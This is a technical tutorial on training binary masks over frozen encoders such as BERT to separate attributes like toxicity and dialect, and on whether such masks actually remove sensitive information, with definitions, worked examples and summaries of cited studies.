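# Learning binary masks over frozen encoders to separate attributes, and whether this removes sensitive information

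## Frozen encoders, masks and what it means to remove an attribute

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text or images and turns each new input into a list of numbers. This list is the input's representation, and each number in it is a unit. The base version of BERT, the text encoder that most work on this subject uses, produces 768 units for a sentence. Nobody assigned meanings to the units, and topic, tone, grammar and traces of who wrote the text are mixed together in them, so a system that needs only one of these attributes also receives the others. Learned binary masks are one attempt to separate them. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights keep their pretrained values, and training only determines which parts of it to switch off.

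A platform that wants to flag toxic tweets might run each one through BERT and train a small classifier on the resulting vectors, using labels from human annotators. These labels can be racially biased. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.35 between African American English and the label "abusive" in a corpus of about 100,000 tweets. A classifier they trained on this corpus marked 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, against 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective, a public toxicity detector, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%.

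The platform wants a vector that encodes a tweet's toxicity, the target attribute, but not its dialect, the sensitive attribute. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the encoder's weights or its units. For example, applying the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) to the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) leaves (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). With one mask for toxicity and another for dialect, the same BERT produces two different vectors for the same tweet. To check whether the toxicity vector still contains information about dialect, an auditor trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict dialect from the finished vectors, then tests it on tweets it has not seen. If the two dialects are equally common in the test, guessing is right 50% of the time, and any accuracy the probe reliably achieves above that is leakage.

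### Why leave the encoder alone

Researchers originally learned binary masks over frozen networks to save storage. The usual way to teach an image classifier a new task was to adjust all its weights, which damages performance on the old task, so practitioners kept a full copy of the network for every task. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) left the weights unchanged. It attached a real-valued score to each weight, switched off weights whose scores fell below a threshold, and trained only the scores and a new final classification layer. Every score started above the threshold, so training began from the intact network. After training, it discarded the scores and kept the resulting mask of zeros and ones.

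A mask of this kind takes one bit per weight, compared with 32 bits for the weight itself, so it adds about 3% to the network's size. Handling six tasks with one masked network took 621 megabytes, compared with 3,222 for six separate networks. On four of the five added tasks, the masked network made slightly fewer errors than a network fine-tuned for that task alone. Its error on the original task could not change because the original weights were kept. Masking did less well on deeper networks. On one of them, the error in identifying a painting's artist was 28.7% with a mask and 24.4% after full fine-tuning.

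Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to BERT and two related encoders. Across eleven language tasks, the masked versions performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones, with one clear exception on a very small dataset. Masking saves space only when several versions share one encoder. One masked BERT took 447 megabytes, slightly more than the 438 for a fine-tuned one, but four masked versions took 474 megabytes, compared with 1,752 for four fine-tuned ones.

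Freezing the encoder is also useful when the aim is to hide an attribute rather than add a task, because anyone can undo the change by removing the mask. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) point out that users may want the original model back, or may want to suppress only some attributes. A model that ranks job candidates should ignore gender, but a model may need that information to answer a question about pregnancy. Retraining the whole model would require a separate large model for each such choice. Their method stores small sparse changes to the weights instead of masks, but the same reasoning applies to masks.

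Anyone who has both the tweet and the encoder can undo the mask by computing the unmasked vector, so a mask can only protect information from someone who receives the masked vector alone. That situation is realistic. Hospitals, for example, have begun to share precomputed image vectors in place of the scans, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what recipients of such vectors can infer about patients.

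### Separation and removal

*Piggyback* trained its masks to make a new task work, not to hide information, and a mask can do that while leaving nearly all of the encoder in place. The mask for recognising flowers switched off 4.5% of the weights. Zhao and colleagues also found that training from different random starting points produced different masks with similar performance on the same task. This suggests that an encoder has many usable ways to get at the same information, so blocking one may not block the others.

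In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) used masks for a new purpose. Their stated aim was to split a representation into distinct, complementary parts. They trained two masks at once on a frozen BERT, one per attribute. The loss groups examples by the attribute each mask should carry, and a penalty discourages overlap between the masks. They tried this on sentiment and film genre, on syntax and meaning, and on toxicity and dialect in tweets.

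That aim combines two goals, and a method can meet one without meeting the other. From here on, separation means that each part predicts its own attribute well, so the toxicity vector predicts toxicity and the dialect vector predicts dialect. Removal means that nobody can recover dialect from the toxicity vector. Two identical copies of the full BERT vector would achieve separation without removing anything. A vector of zeros removes every attribute, so it is useless for prediction. Even a network trained only on the target task tends to encode the sensitive attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder from scratch to predict the sentiment of tweets, on data in which race and sentiment were unrelated. A new classifier could still predict the author's race label from the encoder's vectors 64.5% of the time, where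 chance was 50%.

For many purposes separation is enough. A researcher studying which properties of a text drive a prediction, or a developer who wants a classifier to rely less on dialect, can benefit from a vector that encodes dialect only weakly. A data holder who promises that recipients cannot infer dialect needs removal. Zhang and colleagues had both kinds of use in mind, robustness as well as fairness, and they reported how well a probe recovered the unwanted attribute. The probe's lowest score in their toxicity experiment was 59.8%, much lower than with unmasked BERT but above the 50% expected by chance.

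There is also some doubt about which attribute the probes were recovering. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the author's self-reported race, but Sap and colleagues, using the same corpus, inferred dialect from the words of each tweet with a statistical model, as did Hauzenberger and colleagues. This matters for removal because, if the label is a function of word choice, a vector that carries no information about the label must also carry none about those word choices, including any that bear on toxicity.

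### Three strengths of removal

Write R for the representation, A for the sensitive attribute and Y for the target label. The most demanding of the common definitions is statistical independence:

P(R | A = a) = P(R) for every value a.

When R and A are independent, the vectors of the two dialect groups have the same distribution, and no classifier can predict A better with the vector than without it. Equivalently, the mutual information I(R; A), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is zero. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) bases its definition of full removal on this condition. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) states the condition in terms of functions. R and A are independent if, within a rich enough family of functions,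 no function of R correlates with any function of A.

Linear guardedness asks for much less:

mean(R | A = a) = mean(R) for every value a.

Only the groups' average vectors have to coincide to prevent linear prediction of the attribute A. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent: the group averages coincide, every unit has zero covariance with A, and no linear predictor of A achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (such as log loss or squared error). To see why equal averages imply the third condition, suppose each prediction is replaced by the average prediction for its group. With a convex loss, this cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for a group equals the prediction at the group's average vector. If all groups share that vector, the averaged predictor is a constant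 guess, so the original predictor did no better than the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small step away from the best constant guess along the difference lowers the log loss.

Independence implies linear guardedness, since equal distributions have equal means, but the converse is false. Suppose a unit is −1 or +1 with equal probability for tweets in one dialect and always 0 for tweets in the other. Both averages are 0, so the unit is linearly guarded, yet squaring it identifies the dialect every time. Even the rule "below −0.5 means the first dialect" is right 75% of the time when the dialects are equally common. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A logistic regression, which minimises the log loss, would learn a constant output and fail to detect the dialect.

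The third definition takes the target label into account:

P(R | A = a, Y = y) = P(R | Y = y) for all values a and y.

Under this definition, the vectors look the same in both dialects among toxic tweets, and also among non-toxic tweets, but they may differ by any amount between the two classes. The definition therefore allows whatever the label alone reveals, which can be a great deal. Zhang and colleagues built a deliberately unbalanced training set in which toxic tweets by Black authors made up 42.5%, non-toxic tweets by white authors another 42.5%, and the other two combinations 7.5% each. In that set, someone who knows only whether a tweet is toxic can guess the author's race correctly 85% of the time, without the vector. This is what He and colleagues call imputation. Conditional leakage is the additional information that the vector provides.

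Independence given the label neither implies independence nor follows from it. Suppose the representation is the toxicity label itself. Once the label is known, the representation gives no further information about race, so the third definition holds. But in the lopsided set it predicts race well, and even the group averages differ. He and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with two independent coin flips, Y and A, and let R be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. R is independent of A, but R and Y together determine A exactly.

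The two definitions also collide on the kind of data that motivates the whole exercise. Let β be the difference in the rate of toxic labels between the two groups. If a toxicity score s carries no information about the attribute beyond the label, its group averages must satisfy

mean(s | A = 1) − mean(s | A = 0) = β × (mean(s | Y = 1) − mean(s | Y = 0)).

In the lopsided set, β is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A score that puts toxic tweets one point above non-toxic ones on average must therefore put one group 0.7 points above the other on average. Linear guardedness requires that difference to be zero for any score that is linear in the representation. He and colleagues prove that no useful linear score can satisfy this requirement when label and attribute are associated. The same holds for scores of any form when the requirement is full independence. The association is weaker in the original tweets,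 where the shares that Zhang and colleagues report give a β of about 0.16, but the conflict exists whenever β differs from zero.

On a balanced sample, where β is zero, the conflict disappears, and independence given the label implies plain independence. Zhang and colleagues ran their probes on such a sample. Independence given the label depends only on how vectors are distributed within each combination of label and attribute, so it still holds when the proportions of those combinations change. A representation that achieves plain independence on balanced data can lose it on real-world data, where the proportions may differ.

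Which definition to use depends on whether the label can be trusted. He et al. argue for the conditional version when a recipient is authorised to know Y, such as a diagnosis, because hiding what the diagnosis implies would only make it less accurate. That argument is weaker for toxicity labels on tweets, because part of the association between dialect and toxicity comes from the annotators. When Sap et al. told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the average rating of how offensive tweets in African American English could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditional version allows everything the label reveals about dialect, including the part that comes from the annotators.

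### What a failed classifier proves

All three definitions concern entire distributions, so no finite test of a classifier can establish that they hold. One probe that reliably beats chance on balanced data refutes independence. If a probe fails to beat chance, the information may still be present, and a different classifier, different training or more examples might detect it.

In the standard demonstration, Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict sentiment while a second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict race from the encoder's vectors and the encoder was trained to prevent this. By the end the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which appeared to be a complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on a large set of tweets not used in the adversarial training.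 The new classifier could learn from fixed vectors, whereas the encoder had kept changing while the adversary was training.

A stronger probe narrows the gap but does not close it. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier methods that apply a fixed non-linear transformation to the representation and then remove what a linear classifier can detect in the result, because a different non-linear classifier can still find the attribute. Simai and colleagues describe the resulting doubt as whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". Their own guarantee resolves this doubt only under the assumption of exact independence over the whole population, which training on a finite sample may not achieve.

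Comparing two averages is a simple test of linear guardedness, but averages that match on one sample will differ slightly on the next. If an eraser has forced them to match, a linear probe fitted to the same data must fail, so its failure is not evidence about new tweets. Violations of independence given the label can also go unnoticed. In chest X-rays that He and colleagues had processed to equalise group averages, an attacker using only the vectors predicted the presence of a chest tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube.

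## Choosing what to mask: weights, hidden units or output dimensions

A mask can act on an encoder's weights, its hidden units, or the dimensions of its output vector. This choice determines how many bits there are to learn and store, and whether the masked vector could reveal more about the sensitive attribute than the unmasked one.

### Formulas and sizes

An encoder spends most of its computation multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Let h be the vector that enters one such matrix W, which has a row for each input unit and a column for each output unit. Without a mask, the output is h' = hW, plus constants called biases. Zhang and colleagues leave the biases alone and place a mask M in one of two positions:

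on the weights: h' = h(W ∘ M)

on the hidden units: h' = (h ∘ M)W

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so M has the same shape as what it masks. Applying a mask m to the final vector z gives z ∘ m.

Suppose h = (2, 1) and the rows of W are (3, 1) and (4, 5). The unmasked output hW is (10, 7). Switching off the weight from the first input to the second output changes it to (10, 5). Switching off the first input unit changes it to (4, 5), as does switching off both weights in the first row. Every mask on hidden units is therefore equivalent to some mask on weights. Some weight masks have no equivalent unit mask, because they can cut a unit off from one output and leave it connected to another. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, mask weights for this reason. They compare units to wires, which two computations can share even when they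 use entirely different weights.

BERT-base passes a text through 12 successive blocks, each with six weight matrices. Four of these are 768 by 768, so a weight mask for one of them needs 589,824 bits, while a mask on its input units needs 768. The other two are four times as large, because they lead from 768 units to 3,072 and back. That makes 7,077,888 maskable weights per block and, if every matrix gets its own mask over its inputs, 6,912 maskable units. Zhang and colleagues masked the last six blocks, which gives these totals for one attribute:

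| Mask on | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, last six blocks | 42,467,328 | 5.3 megabytes |
| Hidden units, last six blocks | 41,472 | 5.2 kilobytes |
| Final vector | 768 | 96 bytes |

By the same count, weight masks on ten blocks take 8.8 megabytes. This is close to the difference Zhao and colleagues reported, where BERT with ten masked blocks was 9 megabytes larger than a fine-tuned one.

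### What a mask can newly reveal

Anyone who holds z can compute z ∘ m and run any classifier on the result. The best classifier for z is therefore at least as good as the best classifier for z ∘ m, whatever the attribute A. In terms of mutual information,

I(z ∘ m; A) ≤ I(z; A).

The inequality also holds once the target label is known. Any linear predictor on the masked vector is also a linear predictor on z with zero weight on the masked units, so masking cannot undo linear guardedness. But the inequality does not guarantee that masking removes anything. If several units carry dialect, dropping one may change nothing. The inequality also concerns the best possible classifier, so a probe trained on few examples may still do slightly better on the masked vector, which has fewer irrelevant units to overfit.

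A mask inside the encoder has no such guarantee, because it changes the computation that produces the vector. Suppose one hidden unit holds t + d, where t is 1 for toxic tweets and d is 1 for one of two dialects, and another hidden unit holds −d. A final unit that adds them holds t, so it reveals nothing about dialect beyond what toxicity reveals. If a mask switches off the second hidden unit, or the weight leading from it, the final unit holds t + d. A value of 2 then means that d is 1, and a value of 0 means that d is 0. The mask has exposed dialect, which the intact encoder cancelled out. The only general limit on what such a mask can expose is what the text itself reveals.

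Masking a hidden unit also does not necessarily stop its information from reaching later blocks. BERT adds the input of each attention or feed-forward step to that step's output, so a unit set to zero in the input to one weight matrix can still pass its value on through this residual connection.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, show how much an inner mask can change a network's behaviour. They trained a small translation model on English sentences in which phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested it on sentences in which such phrases modified indirect objects. The unmasked model translated 47.0% of the new sentences correctly. They then froze the model and trained a weight mask on some sentences of the new kind. The masked model translated 91.4% of the other new sentences correctly. On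 a second task, turning sentences into logical formulas, the score rose from 55.3% to 91.2%. These figures measure the model's own answers, so the unmasked network may have contained the necessary information without using it. Given these results, an auditor cannot treat leakage measured on the unmasked vector as an upper limit on leakage from a vector produced with an inner mask.

### How much weight masks can do

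The strongest evidence for weight masks concerns the target attribute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, masked and fine-tuned versions of BERT never scored more than 0.7 points apart. The only clear gap was with RoBERTa, a related encoder, which scored 69.2% with masking and 78.2% with fine-tuning at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Masked BERT also handled unfamiliar data about as well as fine-tuned BERT. After training on one set of film reviews, the masked version classified the sentiment of reviews from another source with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for the fine-tuned version.

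They found that masks generally worked when they began with 3 to 10% of the weights switched off. Starting with 95% off discarded most of what the encoder had learned in pretraining. Starting with only 1% off also hurt performance, which they attributed to the mask having too little room to adapt. For a given number of masked blocks, masking from the top of BERT downwards usually worked better than masking from the bottom upwards. Masks for different tasks also differed more from each other in the upper blocks than in the lower ones. These last two findings favour leaving the lower blocks intact, as Zhang and colleagues did.

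More recent work has applied weight masks to models that answer questions about images. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) froze four such models and trained binary masks on the language component and on the layer that connects it to the image encoder. On a benchmark of questions about images, the smallest model scored 5.7 before any adaptation, 57.8 after full fine-tuning, and 59.1 with a mask that switched off just 0.05% of the weights. Masking 0.01% gave 56.1 and masking 0.1% gave 53.0. On this benchmark, all four models did better than full fine-tuning with a mask of the right size and worse with a somewhat smaller or larger one. The best share of weights to mask ranged from 0.05% to 3%, so a setting that suits one encoder may not suit another.

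These results make weight masks attractive for keeping a target attribute. But if switching off one in every two thousand weights can turn a nearly useless model into a competent one, a small mask can also make the sensitive attribute much easier to read. A loss that rewards only the target task does not prevent this.

### Is the masked part exclusive to one attribute?

A mask that performs well on one task may keep weights that also serve other tasks. To test for this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100, with different inputs and outputs for each pair. They then froze each network and trained a mask on the first sum alone, with a penalty for keeping weights that sum didn't need. Inverting the mask leaves only the weights it had switched off. If the two sums use separate parts of the network, then with the inverted mask it should fail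 on the first sum but still compute the second.

In an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, the inverted mask gave 2% accuracy on the first sum and 100% on the second. In a simpler feedforward network, the split was less clean, at 20% and 94%. Csordás and colleagues point out that the inversion test only works when the two tasks share no weights. When they trained networks to add or multiply numbers with the same inputs and outputs, the two masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between. Toxicity and dialect also share their inputs, the words of the tweet, and both must be encoded in the same 768-unit vector. Some overlap is therefore likely, and an inverted dialect mask would probably damage toxicity prediction too.

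Even a clean result would not show that the information had been removed. Csordás and colleagues measured accuracy through the network's existing output layer, so 2% means only that this network no longer computes the sum, and a new classifier could still compute it from the hidden units. In their experiment on image classifiers, removing the weights that only the class "airplane" needed left the features that airplanes shared with other classes. The network began to label airplanes as birds or ships, which tend to appear against the same blue background.

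### Masks as probes

An ordinary probe has weights of its own, so when it succeeds it may have learned the task itself instead of reading off what the encoder already contained. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, replaced the probe with a mask over the frozen encoder, followed by a simple classification layer. To see how much each method learned by itself, they also applied it to a copy of BERT with all its weights reset to random values. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on the random one. The table compares their masks with a probe that has one hidden layer, with scores out of 100:

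| Task | Pretrained, mask | Pretrained, ordinary probe | Random, mask | Random, ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The masks did better on the pretrained model every time. The evidence that they learn little by themselves is weaker, because it comes mainly from named entities, and the difference for parts of speech is slightly in the opposite direction. When Cao and colleagues reset the encoder but kept its pretrained word vectors, the two methods came within about 1.3 points of each other on all three tasks. These masks were also fairly coarse, switching off the 768 weights of a unit together, and a mask with a separate bit for every weight has more capacity to learn.

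Kumon and Yanaka chose this technique because it is reputed to learn little, and they interpret their masked translation model as a part that the trained network already contained. For leakage, it doesn't matter whether training the mask found that part or created it, since the recipient gets the masked network's output either way. A mask used as a probe can show what an encoder is able to compute, but it requires the encoder and the original text. An ordinary probe is therefore the right test of what a recipient could infer from vectors alone.

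### Ranking dimensions without training

A mask on the final vector does not have to come from gradient descent. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, built one by ranking the units, or dimensions, of CLIP. This is a pair of encoders that turn images and captions into vectors in the same space, so that a search can return the images whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Their procedure has four steps:

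1. Label each image male, female or neutral according to the gendered words in its captions.
2. For each dimension i of the image vector V, estimate the mutual information I(V_i; gender).
3. Delete the m dimensions with the highest estimates from the image vectors, and the same ones from the text vectors.
4. Rank the images for each query by the similarity of the shortened vectors.

Wang and colleagues deleted 100 of 500 dimensions. They measured search bias by subtracting the number of female images in the top ten from the number of male ones, dividing by the sum of the two, and averaging over queries without gendered words. On the photo collection Flickr30K, bias fell from 0.359 to 0.295, which means the male share of gendered images fell from roughly 68% to 65%. The share of queries for which the correct image appeared in the top ten fell from 93.6% to 91.3%. Across all three test sets,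 bias fell by 18 to 24% and this share by 2 to 3 percentage points. Deleting more dimensions soon lowered the share much further. On one test set, it was 86.0% with 100 dimensions deleted and 34.2% with 400 deleted.

Removing a fifth of the vector therefore left about four fifths of the bias. Even when search results are balanced, a classifier can still easily predict gender from the vectors, and Wang and colleagues did not train one on the remaining 400 dimensions to test for this leakage. The ranking also scores each dimension alone, so it can miss information that dimensions carry jointly. Suppose two binary dimensions each take either value with equal probability for both women and men, but always match for women and always differ for men. Each has zero mutual information with gender, so the ranking would keep both, even though together they identify gender every time.

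Karwa and Singh later applied the ranking idea to text in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They built pairs of sentences that isolate ten linguistic properties, including negation and tense, and looked for the BERT dimensions that matter most for each. Besides mutual information, they used recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly fits a model and discards the weakest dimensions. Because the model is fitted to all the remaining dimensions together, this method can in principle pick up combinations that are missed when each dimension is scored separately.

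A mask can also select dimensions from earlier layers. Choi (2023), in *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection*, applied a binary mask to the intermediate outputs of a frozen BERT encoder's layers to isolate the sense in which a text uses a word, because different layers seem to store different kinds of linguistic knowledge. For hiding an attribute, this gives less assurance than masking the final vector. A vector built from several layers can reveal no more than those layers do together, but that may be more than the final vector reveals.

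### What speaks for each choice

Weight masks have the best record at preserving the target attribute, and they can separate two computations that run through the same units. They suit someone who has the encoder, the original texts and enough labels. They take little space to store, but training them takes a lot of memory because it needs a real-valued score for every maskable weight. On the smallest model in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, training masks with values between 0 and 1 used a peak of 55.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 61.2 for full fine-tuning.

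Masks on hidden units need 1,024 times fewer bits than masks on weights, so they are less able to overfit a small training set. They are less precise, but they may still work well. Cao and colleagues varied how much each mask bit covered, from a single weight to an entire matrix. With one bit per matrix, 72 bits in all, they still got high accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical dependencies. Coarse masks are therefore a reasonable first attempt when labels are scarce, although they give no more assurance about leakage than weight masks do.

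Masking the final vector is the safest choice for a data holder who must not increase leakage, because the masked vector cannot leak more than the original. It is also the only option that works on stored vectors, such as those a hospital has already computed from its scans, without running the encoder again. However, the mask can only keep each dimension unchanged or drop it. If the target and the sensitive attribute share most dimensions, dropping enough of them to hide the sensitive attribute will also destroy much of the information about the target.

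## Training two masks on one encoder

Training a mask requires a loss that specifies what the mask should keep, and a way to minimise that loss when each entry can only be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues combined these to train two masks on BERT, one for attribute a and one for attribute b. In the running example, a is toxicity and b is dialect, and the label for dialect is the author's race.

### Triplets

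The training data consist of triplets of texts (x0, x1, x2). The texts x0 and x1 share attribute a and differ in b, while x0 and x2 share b and differ in a. If x0 is a toxic tweet by a Black author, x1 is a toxic tweet by a white author and x2 is a non-toxic tweet by a Black author. With labels yᵃ and yᵇ for the two attributes, the conditions are

yᵃ(x0) = yᵃ(x1) ≠ yᵃ(x2)

yᵇ(x0) = yᵇ(x2) ≠ yᵇ(x1)

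Triplets can also be constructed without labels. To separate meaning from syntax, Zhang and colleagues made x1 by translating x0 into Czech and back, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. They made x2 by keeping the function words of x0, such as "the" and "of", and replacing each content word with another word that BERT predicted as likely in that position.

*Conditional Similarity Networks* (Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos, 2016) used triplets with one mask per attribute before this method did. It compared pictures of shoes by type, heel height, closing mechanism or the gender the shoe was meant for. It trained the encoder along with the masks, so the encoder could learn to put each attribute in its own units, whereas a mask over a frozen encoder can only choose among existing units. Its triplets also controlled one attribute at a time. For example, a triplet for type had two shoes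 of the same type and one of another type, whatever their heel heights.

Controlling both attributes matters when they are correlated in the data. In Zhang and colleagues' skewed training set, the author's race alone predicts toxicity well. But a toxicity vector that encoded only race would fail on every triplet, because it would place x0 next to x2 and far from x1, the reverse of what the toxicity mask should do.

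This design also makes training depend on rare examples. When x0 comes from one of the two common groups (toxic tweets by Black authors and non-toxic tweets by white authors), x1 and x2 both come from the rare groups. Out of 1,000 tweets, only 150 would be in the rare groups. If toxicity and race coincided perfectly, no triplets would exist.

### The loss

Each text goes through BERT twice, once with mask Mᵃ and once with mask Mᵇ. The results are two vectors, zᵃ(x) and zᵇ(x), so a triplet produces six. Each mask has its own triplet loss:

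triplet(a) = max(‖zᵃ(x0) − zᵃ(x1)‖ − ‖zᵃ(x0) − zᵃ(x2)‖ + 2, 0)

triplet(b) = max(‖zᵇ(x0) − zᵇ(x2)‖ − ‖zᵇ(x0) − zᵇ(x1)‖ + 2, 0)

The double bars denote the straight-line distance between two vectors, and 2 is the margin. For the toxicity mask, the loss is zero once x0 is at least 2 units closer to the other toxic tweet than to the non-toxic one. If those distances are 3 and 4, the loss is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If they are 3 and 6, the sum is −1, so the loss is 0 and the triplet stops influencing the mask.

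Without a margin, a mask that switched everything off would have zero loss, since all distances would be zero. With the margin, its loss is 2. The two losses together also penalize using the same mask twice. If Mᵃ and Mᵇ are identical, the difference between the two distances enters one loss with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so the average loss cannot fall below 2. Two copies of the full BERT vector do poorly for this reason.

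When labels are available, Zhang and colleagues add a small classifier for each attribute. For a single text,

class(a) = −log pᵃ

class(b) = −log pᵇ

where pᵃ is the probability that the classifier for a, given zᵃ(x), assigns to the correct label, and pᵇ is the same for b. Neither classifier ever sees the other attribute's vector. Nothing in this term penalises a toxicity vector from which someone could predict dialect.

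A third term discourages the masks from keeping the same parts of the encoder:

overlap = (1/n) Σ_l Σ_ij 1(Mᵃ_lij + Mᵇ_lij > 1)

Here n is the number of masked layers, l runs over those layers, and i and j run over the rows and columns of each layer's mask. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Two binary entries sum to more than 1 only if both are 1, so the term counts the entries that both masks keep and averages this count over layers.

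The complete loss is

loss = λ₁ × (triplet(a) + triplet(b))/2 + λ₂ × overlap + λ₃ × (class(a) + class(b))/2

The experimenter chooses the three λ weights, and λ₃ is zero when there are no labels. Training adjusts only the masks and the two classifiers.

### Learning a mask of zeros and ones

Gradient descent improves a number by changing it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A mask entry has no slight changes available. Zhang and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues before them, therefore threshold real-valued scores, as *Piggyback* did:

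M = 1 if S ≥ τ, and M = 0 otherwise

where S is the score of an entry and τ is a threshold shared by all entries. This alone does not solve the problem. A small change in S nearly always leaves M as it was, so the slope of the loss with respect to S is zero almost everywhere and the scores would never move. The remedy is to compute the slope with respect to M, as if M could vary continuously, and to apply it to S:

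S ← S − η × (∂loss/∂M)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a unit has a score of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5, so the unit is on. The gradient is 0.4, which means that a lower mask value would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new score is 0.52 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.48. That is below the threshold, so the unit switches off.

It can come back. For a weight W_ij that connects input unit h_i to output unit h'_j, the gradient is

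∂loss/∂M_ij = h_i × W_ij × (∂loss/∂h'_j)

The gradient is not multiplied by the current value of M_ij, so a switched-off weight still receives one. If the next gradient for the unit in the example is −0.3, its score rises to 0.51 and it switches on again.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this trick the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They describe it as clearly biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer of thresholded units, but this is not guaranteed in deeper networks. The slope at 1 describes a slight reduction of the mask value, but the actual change is a jump to 0. Suppose the loss as a function of one mask entry M is (M − 0.6)². The loss is 0.16 with the entry on and 0.36 with it off, so the entry should stay on.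 But the slope at 1 is 0.8, which pushes the score down until the entry turns off, and the slope at 0 is −1.2, which pushes the score up again. The score hovers around the threshold, and the final mask depends on when training stops.

In practice, the straight-through estimator's bias has often mattered less than the noise in unbiased estimators. Bengio and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while small gates switched parts of the network on and off. The test error was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with an unbiased one, which also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates.

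More recent results are mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the k highest-scoring attention heads (components that move information between words) in a frozen language model, so the size of the mask is fixed in advance. It trains the scores with a straight-through estimator. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several ways to train masks that rank a model's components by importance. A smooth version of the top-k rule worked best overall, but keeping exactly the top k with a plain straight-through estimator produced pathological rankings for one combination of task and model.

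The overlap count is also a step function, so it has no useful slope. One option is to replace it with the product Mᵃ × Mᵇ, which equals the count when the entries are 0 or 1. The product's slope with respect to Mᵃ is Mᵇ, so it pushes one mask to drop a weight only while the other keeps it.

### Gates that open at random

Another approach makes each mask entry random during training and learns how likely it is to be open. The loss averaged over the random draws then changes smoothly, even though single draws can be exactly 0 or 1. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, introduced the most widely used version, the hard concrete gate. It has one trainable number, log α, and each draw takes three steps:

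1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cut off whatever lies outside 0 and 1: gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

T is a temperature, and lower values push s towards the ends of its range. The stretching is there so that the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1, which s never is. After training, the noise is no longer needed, and the gate becomes

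gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × σ(log α) − 0.1))

The table shows this calculation for three values of log α. The last column gives the chance that the gate is above zero in a random draw during training, with T = 0.5.

| log α | σ(log α) | After stretching | Final gate | Chance of being open in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 99% |

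The final gate is exactly 0 when log α is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when it is above 2.4. During training, a gate that is nearly certain to end up closed still opens in some random draws, so the loss still measures whether opening it helps.

The probabilities in the last column also provide a sparsity penalty. Their sum is the expected number of open gates, which for these three is 0.14 + 0.77 + 0.99 = 1.90. The sum varies smoothly with log α, so adding a multiple of it to the loss makes training close every gate that does not lower the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty. The overlap term, by contrast, does not penalize keeping a useless unit open in one mask as long as the other mask drops it.

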